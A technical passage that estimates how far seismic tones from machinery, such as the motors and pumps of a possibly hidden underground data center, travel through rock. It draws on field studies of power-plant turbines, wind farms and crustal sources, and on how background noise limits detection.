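An unbalanced rotor sends out shear waves at full strength in every direction, because its force turns with the shaft and during each turn points at right angles to the line from the rotor to any given sensor. A force that only pushes back and forth along one line sends no shear wave along that line.

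The choice of Q hardly affects the result near the site but dominates it far away. The table gives peak surface velocities in nm/s for the same motor.

| Q | 200 m | 1 km | 3 km | 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.0000008 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.022 |

The tone's strength in the best and worst rock in the table differs by a factor of less than 3 at 1 km, but by more than 20,000 at 10 km. An inspector who can put a sensor within a kilometer of a suspected cavern can therefore predict the signal fairly well from the force alone. At 10 km the signal depends mostly on the rock, so a claim about detection at that distance is worth little unless someone has measured the rock's Q.

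A velocity of 0.2 nm/s at 30 Hz means the ground moves about a picometer to either side, roughly a hundredth of the width of a hydrogen atom. This velocity is slightly less than the 0.32 nm/s of geophone noise in a band 0.01 Hz wide. The signal grows in proportion to the force, so a badly worn rotor at balance grade G16, which exerts 1,500 N, would produce about 1.4 nm/s at 1 km and 0.008 nm/s at 10 km.

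The frequency that produces the strongest ground motion depends on the distance. A given force moves the ground faster at a higher frequency, but the rock also absorbs more of the vibration. Ground velocity is therefore greatest at f = Qv/(πr), which in this rock is 95 Hz at 1 km and 9.5 Hz at 10 km. Close to the site, low tones are not necessarily stronger than high ones. A 500 kg fan that turns twice a second and exerts 40 N would initially produce 1/90 of the example motor's ground velocity. Its tone would be the stronger of the two only beyond about 15 km, where both would be minute.

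The power that leaves the motor as seismic waves is also minute. *Diffuse wave density and directionality in anisotropic solids* (2007) gives a general formula for the average power that an oscillating force radiates. For uniform rock it reduces to

P = (2πf)² F² / (24πρ) × (2/v_S³ + 1/v_P³),

where v_S and v_P are the shear and compressional speeds. With a compressional speed of 5,200 m/s, a 240 N force along one line radiates 0.8 microwatts. A rotating force equals two such forces at right angles, so the rotor radiates 1.6 microwatts. The motor delivers about 300 kW, and only one part in about 200 billion of that becomes seismic waves.

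The figure is low because the rock is stiff. A force does work only if the thing it pushes moves, and 240 N barely moves hard rock. For the soil in the first table, with a density of 1,900 kg/m³, the displacement formula gives about 140 times more motion than for hard rock, but absorption cancels this difference after roughly 160 m. Strong vibration in the soil right beside a plant is therefore poor evidence of how far the plant's tones carry through rock.

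### JASON's formula and its ranges

Happer and colleagues give a formula of their own for the velocity amplitude A at a distance R from a source with P watts of acoustic power:

A ≈ 2.5 µm/s × (100 m / R) × √(εP / 1 W) × exp(−α f R / c).

Here ε is the share of the power that enters the ground, c is the wave speed and α describes absorption. If α equals π/Q, the last factor is the absorption formula above.

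The constant of 2.5 µm/s fits soil or soft sediment. In hard rock the velocity would be about 0.8 µm/s, a third as much. If a power P spreads evenly over a sphere, the root-mean-square velocity is √(P / (4πR²ρc)). Getting 2.5 µm/s from 1 W at 100 m requires a ρc of about 1.3 million kg per square meter per second. Soil with a density of 2,000 kg/m³ and the JASON soil speed of 500 m/s has a ρc of 1.0 million, while rock at the JASON rock speed of 5,000 m/s has 13.5 million. If A is a peak value, the required ρc doubles to 2.5 million, still far below that of rock.

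A factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in ε. Happer and colleagues state that the coupling of machines to the ground was beyond the scope of their study. Treating the 1 W in the formula as typical of a pump would give 250 nm/s at 1 km before absorption, about a thousand times more than the running example. The force on the floor is a much better starting point than the machine's power.

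The same report says that sensors must be within about 20 to 60 m of a source in soil, or 200 to 600 m in rock, to record it reliably at the highest frequencies. These distances equal Q wavelengths at 250 Hz, the top of the band the report considers. The report takes Q to be 10 to 30, and a 250 Hz wave is 2 m long in soil at 500 m/s and 20 m long in rock at 5,000 m/s. At any frequency, absorption over Q wavelengths leaves e^(−π), or about 4%, of the amplitude.

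By this rule, lower tones carry farther. In the same rock, the distance is 0.4 to 1.3 km for a transformer's 120 Hz hum and 1.7 to 5 km for a 30 Hz rotation tone. The JASON figures of a few hundred meters therefore do not apply to the main tones of large motors. They are also somewhat high at 250 Hz, because they use a wave speed of 5,000 m/s, which is typical of compressional waves. With a shear-wave speed of 3,000 m/s, the range in rock would be 120 to 360 m.

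The rule does not include source strength or background noise, so it indicates where absorption becomes severe but cannot give a detection range. In the running example, Q wavelengths is 10 km, and at that distance the motor moves the ground at only 0.001 nm/s.

### Decay measured near Vienna

*Characteristics of the Ambient Seismic Field on a Large-N Seismic Array* (Schippkus, Garden and Bokelmann, 2020) provides a test of these rules on an unusually dense array. An oil company laid out 10,532 stations, each combining 12 or 24 geophones, over about 500 km² east of Vienna. The stations were 40 m apart along lines 400 m apart. They recorded the background vibration in the daytime for six days in January 2018, before the company began its own survey. The area contains wind turbines, hundreds of oil pumpjacks, power lines, a railway and gas pipelines.

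For each type of source, Schippkus and colleagues plotted power spectral density against distance, r, and fitted a power law. They left out stations within 400 m of any other known source. With geometric spreading alone, power would fall as r⁻² for body waves and r⁻¹ for surface waves.

| Source | Frequency | Fitted decay of power | Distance at which it fades into the background |
|---|---|---|---|
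| 13 wind turbines of 3 MW each | 1.13 Hz | r^−0.8 | About 250 m |
| The same turbines | 10 Hz | r^−2.6 | About 750 m |
| Oil pumpjacks | 10 Hz | r^−0.6 | A few hundred meters |
| Power lines | 50 Hz | r^−1.1, or r^−2.5 without the apparently inactive lines | About 100 m |
| Gas pipelines | All | No clear decay | No clear signal |

The turbine measurements agree best with theory. At 1.13 Hz, absorption should be slight, and the measured decay is close to that of a surface wave, as expected. To explain the decay at 10 Hz, Schippkus and colleagues favor spherical spreading, perhaps because the vibration traveled partly as sound in the air, and consider absorption much less important. But absorption in soft ground could produce the same curve. At a distance of 250 m, a 10 Hz surface wave would decay locally as r^−2.6 if its speed were 1,000 m/s, the value they used to model passing trains, and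 Q were 10.

The two explanations predict very different losses farther out. Between 750 m and 10 km, a power law of r^−2.6 reduces the power by a factor of about 800, whereas absorption at a constant Q of 10 would reduce it by a factor of more than 10²⁵. Schippkus and colleagues mention that Stammler and Ceranna measured a decay of r^−2.7 between 1 and 8 km from wind turbines in Germany, although with only a few stations. A signal that followed such a law out to 8 km cannot have stayed in soil with a Q of 10 and probably took a deeper path through firmer rock.

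Of these sources, the pumpjacks are most like industrial pumps. At 10 Hz their power clearly fell with distance. Schippkus and colleagues liken this decay to that of a surface wave, though power fell more slowly, with an exponent of −0.6 rather than the −1 of pure surface-wave spreading. Idle machines may account for some of the difference, because the list of pumpjacks did not distinguish active from idle ones. A few stations quite close to a pumpjack recorded little vibration, which would flatten the fit. The exponent is therefore only weak evidence that pump vibration weakens unusually slowly with distance.

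The lack of a signal from the pipelines is weak evidence about pumps, because gas flowing smoothly through a pipe exerts little force on it. The area's large gas hub produced clear vibration, but the stations near it recorded too little data for a decay curve.

The short distances in the table do not apply directly to a mountain. Young sediments cover the whole survey area, which has no hard-rock sites, and its towns and busy roads make it noisy. Schippkus and colleagues also compared ordinary spectra rather than trying to recover a known, steady tone from days of recording, which would have extended the range.

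Closer to machines, the basic rules of spreading and absorption can fail to predict how much a tone weakens. *Characterization of the Virgo Seismic Environment* (2011) compares the vibration of machines at Virgo, a gravitational-wave detector in Italy, with the vibration that reached the experimental areas. The tones weakened by a factor of about 3 within some 30 m and by a factor of more than 10 beyond 80 m. A law that combined spreading with absorption did not fit most of the cases. The machine platforms were about 10 m across, or about one wavelength, so they did not act as point sources, and they may also have resonated. An inspector therefore could not reliably work out the force of a pump from one sensor a few tens of meters away.

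### Depth

The amplitude of a surface wave falls with depth. Di Giovanni (2026), in *Environmental noise challenges for the Einstein Telescope*, a review for a planned underground gravitational-wave detector, gives the approximate rule exp(−2πfz/v) for frequency f, depth z and wave speed v. By this rule, the amplitude of a 30 Hz wave in hard rock falls by a factor of 2.7 every 15 m. The exact solution for a uniform solid falls more slowly, but at 30 Hz the vertical motion at 200 m is still only about 1% as strong as at the surface. At 2 Hz, it is practically as strong as at the surface. Di Giovanni also reports that at KAGRA, a detector more than 200 m underground in a Japanese mine, ground vibration above 1 Hz is about a hundred times weaker than on the surface.

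The same reduction applies to a buried source, because the response between two points stays the same if the source and the sensor change places. A motor at a depth of 200 m produces only about 1% of the 30 Hz surface wave it would produce at ground level, while a slow fan at 2 Hz loses almost nothing. For most machine tones, depth therefore greatly weakens the surface wave, which is the wave type that loses the least amplitude to spreading. Depth affects the body wave much less. For a sensor 1 km away horizontally, moving the motor from 100 m to 300 m down lengthens the direct path by only about 40 m.

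### Layers and fractures

Wave speed usually increases with depth, which bends waves back toward the surface. A distant sensor can therefore receive a tone that has traveled mostly through deep, firm rock. The last few meters can still change its strength considerably. When a wave passes from hard rock into soft soil, the motion grows because the same energy flow moves lighter, softer material. The soil can also trap waves and resonate. *Effects of near-surface sedimentary structure on Newtonian noise for the Einstein Telescope* (2026) used a computer model of sediment over bedrock and found that sediment with a shear-wave Q of only 5 damped the waves and suppressed the resonance, while a high Q let the trapped waves persist and shake the surface more strongly.

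Bare rock also varies from place to place. Eulenfeld and colleagues compared surface stations around Helsinki, most of them on bedrock, with two sensors in boreholes about 300 m deep. Some surface stations were close to neutral at all frequencies. At a few others, the energy at high frequencies was up to 100 times the neutral level, which means 10 times the amplitude. The predicted 0.2 nm/s at 1 km could therefore be several times larger at one spot than at another.

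Fractures weaken a tone by scattering it and by absorbing it, as friction and fluid moving in the cracks turn vibration into heat. The contents of the pores can greatly affect this absorption. *Inelastic Dissipation in Wobbling Asteroids and Comets* describes an experiment in which a piece of lunar basalt had a Q of about 60 in ordinary air and about 3,300 after a hard vacuum had drawn out the trapped gases. The rock around a cavern is rarely so dry, and blasting adds new cracks.

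Scattering only redirects the energy, so some of it arrives later. In an earthquake signal, this weakens the first sharp pulse and lengthens the rest. The delay hardly matters for a machine that runs all day, because the scattered waves arrive at the same frequency as the direct wave. The waves add up at some places and cancel at others, and at 30 Hz in hard rock the strong and weak spots may be about 50 m apart. A single sensor could be at a weak spot, which is a good reason to use several.

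### The cavern itself

At 30 Hz, the shear wave is 100 m long, several times the width of a typical hall (about 20 m). A wave that long passes around the hall with little change, and a motor on the hall floor acts much like a force inside solid rock. *Terrestrial Gravity Fluctuations* offers some indirect support. It calculates how body waves scatter from a spherical cavity and finds that the scattering barely affects estimates of the gravity noise inside the cavity. This does not prove the point, because gravity noise is a different quantity from the vibration that leaves a machine hall.

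At 120 Hz the wave is 25 m long, about the width of the hall, so the hall's shape begins to matter. The walls and roof reflect part of the wave, and a row of parallel halls, as in many mines, could partly shield sensors on one side. The floor matters at all frequencies. Many underground halls have a concrete slab on crushed stone, and this floor can pass on more or less of the force than bare rock, depending on how close the tone is to the slab's resonance. An estimate for a real site would need a vibration test on that floor, which an outside inspector is unlikely to get.

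## Machine tones recorded tens of kilometers away

In hard rock of ordinary quality, the 240 N motor from the running example barely moves the ground 10 km away. Yet seismologists have recorded machine tones at distances of 100 km and more, some of which puzzled them for decades. Most of the tones came from hydroelectric turbines, which are far heavier and slower than the machines in a typical cooling plant.

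### The line at 2.083 Hz

Seismologists found narrow peaks near 2 Hz in the early 1960s, when they began to compute detailed spectra of ground noise. Bokelmann and Baisch (1999), in *Nature of Narrow-Band Signals at 2.083 Hz*, recount the early attempts to explain them. In 1964 Walker and colleagues found tones that lasted for days but started and stopped abruptly, so they suspected an industrial source. In 1967 Douze lowered seismometers into boreholes and found that several of the tones, unlike ordinary noise, did not weaken with depth, even at 2,900 m. A simple surface wave at 2 Hz would almost vanish at that depth.

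In *Monochromatic Components of the Seismic Noise in the NORSAR Area*, Hjortenberg and Risbo (1975) found small changes in the signal's frequency, which ruled out gravitational waves from a pulsar, a collapsed star that spins at a very regular rate. Steinwachs had considered a source in space in 1974 because the signal seemed to occur all over the world. That study compared 25 stations across Germany but analyzed the recordings in 20-second pieces, too short to reveal these changes, which were much smaller than 0.05 Hz.

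Plesinger and Wielandt had already come close to identifying the source of the European peak. They split it into two lines, one with a steady frequency and one whose frequency varied, and found the same two patterns in the western and eastern European power grids, which ran separately at the time. They suggested a large piston compressor as the source of the western line.

### The Hunderfossen power plant

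Hjortenberg and Risbo used recordings from NORSAR, a large seismic array in Norway. Besides the 2.083 Hz line, they found a tone at 2.78 Hz, which they traced to a hydroelectric plant. Bungum and colleagues identify the plant as Hunderfossen in a chapter of *Final Technical Report NORSAR Phase 3* (Berteussen, 1975). Its rotating mass turns 166⅔ times a minute, or 2.78 times a second, which is the grid's 50 Hz divided by 18. Generators of this type are synchronous machines, which have no slip, so their speed is exactly the grid frequency divided by the number of pole pairs.

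The attribution of the tone to the plant is secure. The nearest seismometers were 4 to 14 km away, and the tone varied between 2.774 and 2.781 Hz with the grid frequency. At 4.7 km, the ground moved almost entirely at right angles to the direction of the plant. Bungum and colleagues concluded from this in *Final Report NORSAR Phase 3* (Berteussen, 1976) that the tone traveled as shear waves.

They did not know exactly how the plant shook the ground, but thought a slight eccentricity in a rotating mass of a few hundred tons could explain it. A 300-tonne rotor balanced to grade G6.3 would exert about 33,000 N at this speed, about 140 times the force in the running example.

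The 2.083 Hz line did not follow the local grid, so Hjortenberg and Risbo suspected a more distant source.

### A gap of eleven hours

Bokelmann and Baisch studied a seismic spectral line at about 2.08 Hz in April 1997, using about 15 stations spread over Germany and GERESS, an array of 25 sensors within about 4 km in Bavaria. The frequency matched the rotation rate of a synchronous machine with 24 pole pairs on a 50 Hz supply (50 Hz ÷ 24). At most of the quiet stations, the ground moved by 0.2 to 0.6 nm, or 2.6 to 7.9 nm/s. Two decades earlier, Plesinger and Wielandt had measured 4 nm, or about 52 nm/s, at a station 60 km north of GERESS.

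On the fourth day of a six-day recording, the tone faded or disappeared for 11 hours at all the eastern stations but continued in the west. Unrelated machines would be unlikely to stop and restart together, so Bokelmann and Baisch concluded that a single machine dominated the signal in the east and that its operator had shut it down for those hours.

To locate the machine, the study measured the direction of the waves at GERESS and at a second, temporary array in Bavaria. The two directions crossed near the northern part of the German–Czech border. All stations within 300 km of that area lost most or all of the signal during the gap, which is the basis for the study's claim that the tone travels more than 300 km. The location is rough because the direction from GERESS is uncertain by 12°, or about 40 km to either side at a distance of 200 km, and the study did not identify the machine.

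The waves crossed GERESS at about 4 km/s, the same speed as the strongest shear waves from a mining tremor in Poland and an earthquake in Italy. Bokelmann and Baisch therefore identified the tone as mostly Lg, a shear wave trapped between the surface and the base of the Earth's crust. Like surface waves, trapped waves spread mainly sideways and weaken slowly, but they fill the whole crust. This would explain why Douze still found the tones deep in boreholes.

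### Lake Baikal and the Alps

Liu and Gao (2001), in *Characterization of a Continuous, Very Narrowband Seismic Signal near 2.08 Hz*, found a similar tone in Asia. Their data came from a 1992 earthquake study with seismographs along a 1,280 km profile from north of Lake Baikal to southern Mongolia. The tone appeared at most of the stations. At the two stations where it was strongest, 32 km apart, its strength rose and fell in step for 45 days, including a drop to a quarter of its normal level for about a week. Near the Gobi desert, its amplitude was about 0.1% of that at those two stations.

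Liu and Gao fitted the amplitudes with a spreading term, r^(−α), multiplied by the absorption factor from the previous section. The exponent α was between 0.49 and 0.69 for the three directions of ground motion, closer to the 0.5 expected for surface waves than to the 1 expected for body waves. The product Qv was about 1,700 km/s, which gives a Q of 485 if the waves travel at 3.5 km/s.

The fitted source positions are about 45 to 70 km northeast of Irkutsk, which has a large hydroelectric station. Liu and Gao propose this station as one possible source. Its rotors turn 125 times a minute, or 2.083 times a second. They write that each rotor has 12 pole pairs, but 125 turns a minute on a 50 Hz grid requires 24, which makes the match less certain. A similar plant near the northern end of the profile has several times the output, yet produced no significant tone at this frequency. Liu and Gao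 suggest that its rotors may be more symmetrical. If so, a large machine can run without a detectable tone, and the absence of a tone at a suspected site would be weak evidence that no machinery is there.

*Persistent monochromatic seismic signals across central Europe* (Fuchs and Bokelmann, 2021) traces tones in part of Europe to the power grid, using a dense network of seismic stations called AlpArray. The tones appeared as spectral lines at 1.72, 2.08, 2.77 and 4.16 Hz, which are 50 Hz divided by 29, 24, 18 and 12. At any one station, these lines shifted together by up to 0.4%, exactly as the grid frequency did. Lines at other frequencies did not follow the grid.

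Fuchs and Bokelmann confirmed that the lines were ground motion and not electrical interference in the instruments, which could also have explained such a close match. They matched the lines to the reported speeds of turbines in river power plants in southern Germany and Austria, and followed the signals to almost 100 km from the plants. That is less than the 300 km in the 1997 study, but the evidence is better because the sources are known.

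### Tones across the United States

*Mapping seismic tonal noise in the contiguous United States* (Marcillo and MacCarthy, 2020) searched for tones with overtones in a year of data from each of 1,732 stations of the Transportable Array, a grid of seismometers that moved across the country in stages. The search produced about 1.5 million detections, or 2.4 per station per day. The stations were about 75 km apart (EarthScope, *Transportable Array*), so a machine inside the grid was never more than about 53 km from one.

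Six narrow bands contained 22% of the detections. The last column of the table compares these bands, by simple arithmetic, with the frequencies of wind turbines and of synchronous machines on the American 60 Hz grid.

| Band | Detections | Possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.95 Hz | 104,000 | Blade-pass frequency of a three-bladed wind turbine at 18 to 19 rpm |
| 1.80–1.85 Hz | 37,000 | 60 Hz ÷ 33, or twice the wind-turbine frequency |
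| 2.50–2.55 Hz | 46,000 | 60 Hz ÷ 24 |
| 3.30–3.35 Hz | 37,000 | 60 Hz ÷ 18 |
| 5.00–5.05 Hz | 62,000 | 60 Hz ÷ 12 |
| 5.45–5.50 Hz | 45,000 | 60 Hz ÷ 11 |

The matches near 5 Hz are the most convincing because the frequencies that divide evenly into 60 Hz are about 0.4 Hz apart there. Near 2 Hz, they are so close together that a match could easily be a coincidence. Marcillo and MacCarthy also attribute the regional patterns to wind and hydroelectric power.

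Pumps can make such tones too. The Seismological Society of America's *Mapping Industrial "Hum" in the U.S* (2019) reports that Marcillo's list of sources included large water pumping stations in Washington State and California and the turbines of the Hoover Dam. Marcillo said the map concerned big machines, not "something like the air conditioner in a house". An earlier conference abstract, *Detection and localization of low frequency industrial noise* (Marcillo and Maccarthy, 2018), gives the range of industrial vibration as several tens of kilometers.

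The survey could not have found most of the motors in a data center. The stations recorded 40 samples a second, which limits them to frequencies below 20 Hz and excludes the rotation tone of a four-pole motor and the hum of a transformer. An eight-pole motor's rotation tone, at 14.8 Hz, is within the limit, but its first overtone is not, so a search for tones with overtones would probably miss it. The lack of motor tones on the map is therefore not evidence about how far they travel.

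EarthScope later had better data from a few of these sites. *The Legacy of the USArray Transportable Array* describes 159 stations in the central and eastern states that stayed in service and now record 100 samples a second, which is enough to register a 30 Hz tone.

### Wind turbines

Wind turbines are useful for comparison because their positions are public and they stop when the wind drops. *The detection of wind-turbine noise in seismic records* (2018) reports that a Texas station with many turbines within 100 km recorded persistent tones between 0.7 and 1 Hz, while another station, about 250 km from the nearest turbines, recorded none. Monthly detections at the first station rose as wind power in the state grew.

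Detection ranges are shorter where researchers have placed sensors at measured distances. *Experimental quantification of seismic signals induced by wind turbines* (Zieger, 2019) reports detecting German turbines up to 9 km away. The thesis also cites earlier detections at 11 km for a 1.7 Hz tone in Italy and 18 km for a 4.3 Hz tone in the United States.

The Sardinian wind farm in *Seismic noise characterization for the Buddusò–Ala dei Sardi wind park (Sardinia, Italy)* (Diaferia, Molinari and colleagues, 2025) resembles a mountain site more closely, because it stands on granite in a very quiet region. Nine seismic stations along a 15 km line recorded the farm's 69 turbines for about eight weeks. The strongest tones, at 3.4, 5.0, 6.8 and 9.5 Hz, came from the towers swaying and twisting. The 3.4 Hz tone was detectable up to 13 km from the nearest turbine. Di Giovanni reports that at full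 operation the farm's vibration also reaches sensors 250 m underground more than 17 km away.

In Sardinia the amplitude fell roughly as r⁻², so a tenfold increase in distance weakened a tone by a factor of 100. With the Baikal exponent of 0.6, spreading would weaken it by a factor of 4. The Baikal fit describes trapped waves over hundreds of kilometers and may greatly underestimate the loss over the first ten. Even in granite, vibration above 10 Hz was much weaker 2.5 km from the first station. Some of that apparent loss may be due to airborne sound picked up at the first station, which was only 10 m from a turbine.

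### A 2 Hz tone and a 30 Hz tone over 100 km

A cooling plant's motors mostly produce tones at 12 to 60 Hz, well above those of river turbines. The table shows how much of a tone's amplitude remains after 100 km if absorption is the only loss. It uses the formula from the previous section and assumes Q is the same at all frequencies.

| Rock | Qv | 2 Hz tone keeps | 30 Hz tone keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
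| Hard rock of the running example | 300 km/s | 12% | One part in 44 trillion |
| Crust around Lake Baikal | 1,700 km/s | 69% | 0.4% |
| Very sound granite | 3,500 km/s | 84% | 7% |

No motor could be strong enough to overcome this loss at 30 Hz in ordinary hard rock. In the Baikal crust, the 30 Hz tone weakens by a factor of about 250, which a strong enough source could overcome.

Japanese researchers have built such a source for ACROSS, a system for monitoring the Earth's crust. The source shakes the ground by spinning an off-center weight whose rotation follows GPS time. *Continuous observation of seismic wave velocity and apparent velocity* (Saiga, Yamaoka and colleagues, 2006) describes three of these machines at the Tono mine, fixed to a concrete foundation in a pit 2.3 m deep. The largest exerts up to 200,000 N, yet a person 10 m away can barely feel the vibration.

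Ueno, Yoshida and colleagues report in *The observation and analysis of ACROSS signals by seismic networks (Part I)* that the source ran at 25 Hz for 11 days with a force of 96,000 N in the first test. They cut the recordings into 100-second pieces and added them together, which strengthened the tone relative to the noise. This revealed signals as weak as 0.01 to 0.1 nm/s at distances up to 100 km, so long-range detection does not require a low frequency.

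The result also allows a rough check on the table. Without absorption, the formula for uniform rock predicts about 1 nm/s at 100 km for this force. If the weak signals came from the most distant stations, 1 to 10% of the amplitude remained, which corresponds to a Qv of 1,700 to 3,400 km/s. That is similar to the Baikal value, although the source and the rock are quite different.

A data center would be hard to detect at this distance because its machinery exerts so little force. The motor in the running example exerts 1/400 of the force of the Japanese source, and at 100 km it would produce ground motion of at most 0.0003 nm/s. Because random noise falls only with the square root of the recording time, the 11 days of recording would have to become about 5,000 years.

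By the formulas of the previous section, the same motor would produce 0.01 nm/s at shorter distances, about 5 km in rock with a Q of 100 and about 17 km in rock with a Q of 1,000. To detect it at those distances, an analyst would need stations as quiet as the Japanese ones and a tone as steady as one locked to GPS, but an induction motor's tone is much less steady.

Kunitomo and Kumazawa's *Seismic ACROSS as a potential technology for geophysical exploration and monitoring* reports a later Japanese test that used less force per tone, about 2,700 N in each spectral line. Some 70 stations up to about 100 km away received the signal. A hundred copies of the example motor would together exert about 2,400 N. But the test signal contained about 460 lines between 10 and 19 Hz, all at known frequencies, and the analysis combined them, so the test does not prove that a single 2,700 N tone is detectable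 at that distance.

River turbines seem to be even stronger sources. To move the ground by 0.2 nm at 100 km, a 2.083 Hz source would need a force of about 3 million N if its waves spread in all directions. If their amplitude instead fell as r^(−0.6) beyond the first wavelength, the source would need about 560,000 N. Even a 300-tonne rotor balanced to G6.3 exerts only 25,000 N at that speed. Pressure swings in the water, several turbines running together, or poor balance might supply the rest of the force. Pressure swings can also act on a pump, so 240 N may be an underestimate for a pump that runs badly.

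### Slow machines at a data center

The obvious candidate is a cooling-tower fan. The 8 m fan described earlier rotates at almost the same frequency as the European line, but it exerts only about 40 N. It also stands on a light tower, whereas a turbine sits in concrete on a riverbed. The fan's blade-pass tone is higher, at 16 Hz, which is not especially low.

The large piston compressor that Plesinger and Wielandt suspected is more like the strong sources, because heavy pistons moving back and forth are hard to balance. Data centers generally use screw or centrifugal chillers, which run much faster.

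Larger water pumps turn more slowly. Ordinary four-pole pumps can supply the 0.24 m³ a second that a 10 MW site needs, but a 1,000 MW site would need 24 m³ a second. Its intake pumps would probably resemble those at large power stations, which turn a few hundred times a minute, producing rotation tones between about 3 and 10 Hz. Such pumps might well be detectable at tens of kilometers, like the pumping stations on the American map, but a secret site of 10,000 chips would not need them.

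A private power plant could be the strongest source of low-frequency vibration. Some off-grid plants use two-stroke diesels of the type found in large ships. These engines turn about 100 times a minute, or 1.7 times a second, and have moving parts that weigh many tonnes. A hidden site with its own large hydroelectric station could produce tones that travel 100 km, but those tones would reveal the turbines, not what they power.

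## Background noise and how long recordings bring out a steady tone

The 240 N motor of the running example moves the ground at about 0.2 nm/s at a distance of 1 km, and at about 0.001 nm/s at 10 km. Wind, water, traffic and other machines move the ground much more, even in quiet places. An analyst can still recover the motor's tone because it is concentrated near 30 Hz, while the noise is spread over many frequencies. How long a recording this takes depends on the noise level near 30 Hz and how steady the tone's frequency is.

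### What shakes the ground between 1 and 150 Hz

Wind shakes trees and buildings, and their roots and foundations pass the motion on to the soil. According to Bormann and Wielandt, the resulting noise extends from about 0.5 Hz up to somewhere between 15 and 60 Hz. It becomes noticeable at wind speeds of 3 to 4 m/s. At 5 m/s it can raise the noise near 1 Hz by 10 to 20 dB, and above 8 m/s it may reach several hundred meters underground. Running water also adds noise. At NORESS, a seismic array in Norway, the spring runoff raised it by up to 15 dB between 0.5 and 15 Hz.

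People are the main source of noise at these frequencies in most inhabited places. Bormann and Wielandt repeat old rules of thumb for siting a sensitive station: 25 km from power plants and rock crushers, 15 km from railways, 6 km from highways and at least 1 km from smaller roads. The rules are cautious, but machinery can cause problems at such distances. For decades, a steam engine driving a steel press 16 km away spoiled the records of the German station at Moxa with a 2 Hz peak.

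Geology affects the noise as well as the signal. In *Seismic background noise levels across the continental United States*, Anthony, Ringler and Wilson (2022) analyzed 1,679 stations and found that noise at 5 Hz in the eastern states comes mostly from human activity. Wet, sandy sediments in the southeast can amplify it by more than 20 dB. The quietest region was the Intermountain West, which has few people and much crystalline rock. A country hiding a data center inside a mountain would probably choose similar terrain, where low background noise would make the machinery easier to detect.

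Noise from human activity follows the working day. *First results from a borehole network for the seismic characterization* (D'Onofrio, Koley and colleagues, 2026) reports noise recorded from January to August 2026 near the border of the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany, a candidate site for the Einstein Telescope. Even 250 to 320 m underground, the noise between 2 and 15 Hz was 5 to 8 dB higher at midday than at night. With 8 dB less noise, an analyst needs only about a sixth of the recording time to bring out a steady tone, so night recordings are much more useful than day recordings.

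Two of the boreholes were deliberately placed close to a railway. Near the track, a passing train raised the noise 30 to 50 dB above the background between 3 and 15 Hz. Short bursts like this can dominate a long average, since a disturbance 40 dB above the background that lasts 1% of the time makes the average noise power about a hundred times higher. Removing the bursts avoids this, and losing that recording time has a much smaller effect. At the station nearest the track, the software flagged 7.5% of the recording time as disturbed. Without the disturbances, all four boreholes had nearly the same background.

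### Boreholes and mines

Much of the noise travels as surface waves, which weaken with depth, so a sensor in a borehole or mine avoids part of it. Most comparisons that Bormann and Wielandt cite found 10 to 30 dB less noise in boreholes, with most of the improvement in the first 100 m. In the Mátra mountains of Hungary, *First report of long term measurements of the MGGL laboratory* (2016) found that horizontal noise in a mine was about 10 dB weaker than at the surface between 2 and 4 Hz, and more than 20 dB weaker at higher frequencies. *Characterization of the seismic environment at the Sanford Underground Laboratory, South Dakota* (2010) reports that noise above 1 Hz was about ten times weaker at a depth of 4,100 feet (1,250 m) than at 300 feet (90 m).

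Placing a sensor in a borehole reduces noise less at a quiet site. In a chapter of *Semiannual Technical Summary* (Tronrud, 1983), Bungum compared a surface sensor in Norway with one 60 m down. The deeper sensor had over 10 dB less noise above 20 Hz, but that only brought it close to the surface noise level at other Norwegian sites with less human activity nearby.

Burying a sensor can also weaken the signal it records. The arriving wave and its reflection double the motion at the surface but can cancel below it. For a 30 Hz shear wave traveling straight up through hard rock, they cancel almost completely at a depth of 25 m, a quarter of a wavelength. Anyone drilling a hole for a sensor should therefore choose its depth to suit the expected tones, or install sensors at several depths.

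### Noise levels in numbers

A tone is easier to compare with the square root of a noise density than with a level in decibels. Happer and colleagues give a ground noise range of −40 to −80 dB relative to 1 (µm/s)² per hertz for 10 to 100 Hz, which converts to 10 to 0.1 nm/s per √Hz. Their geophone self-noise of −50 dB converts to 3.2 nm/s per √Hz.

Later, wider surveys suggest that the real range is larger. Seismologists usually compare stations with two curves that Peterson drew in 1993 around the noise spectra of a worldwide network. At 10 Hz, where they end, the curves are at 0.06 and 420 nm/s per √Hz (converted from the values in Bormann and Wielandt). Wolin and McNamara (2020), in *Establishing high-frequency noise baselines to 100 Hz*, extended them to 100 Hz with data from many stations, most of them temporary. They caution that nobody has yet established the lowest noise level at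 these frequencies, because too few good permanent stations record them. Background noise levels are therefore much less certain for a transformer's hum at 100 or 120 Hz than for a motor's rotation tone.

*Impact of correlated seismic and correlated Newtonian noise on the Einstein Telescope* (Janssens, Boileau and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of sensors a few hundred meters apart. Its method measures the motion both sensors share, so the noise of a single sensor would be higher than the paper's values in the table.

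| Place | Frequency | Noise, nm/s per √Hz |
|---|---|---|
| JASON's range | 10–100 Hz | 0.1 to 10 |
| Peterson's low and high curves | 10 Hz | 0.06 and 420 |
| Norwegian bedrock, surface (Bungum) | 10 Hz | 0.2 |
| The same | 30 Hz | 0.04 |
| Dutch surface geophones, shared motion | Up to 50 Hz | 1 to 10 |
| Homestake mine, South Dakota, 610 m deep, shared motion | Up to 40 Hz | 0.1 to 10 |
| Border-region borehole, quietest of four | 5 Hz | About 1 |

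Bungum's measurements are the most relevant to a site inside a mountain. Above 2 or 3 Hz, the Norwegian noise varied very little from place to place, and it kept falling with frequency up to 50 Hz wherever no human source was close. At 30 Hz it was less than half of JASON's lowest value. Bungum found similar levels in published spectra from Lajitas, a very quiet site in Texas, and suggested that noise might be this low worldwide, away from local human sources.

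The same data show that the geophone figure is not a fundamental limit. The Norwegian instruments, already in use in the early 1980s, resolved noise of about 0.025 nm/s per √Hz at 40 Hz, more than a hundred times below that figure. According to Bormann and Wielandt, most of such sensors' self-noise comes from the coil's electrical resistance and the amplifier. A better amplifier and a heavier moving mass reduce this noise but make the sensor more expensive.

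### The gain from a longer recording

The spectrum of a recording T seconds long sorts vibration into frequency bins 1/T hertz wide. This is about the smallest frequency difference the recording can resolve, because two tones 1/T hertz apart get out of step by exactly one cycle in T seconds. The bins are 0.01 Hz wide for a 100-second recording and 0.0001 Hz wide for a 10,000-second recording.

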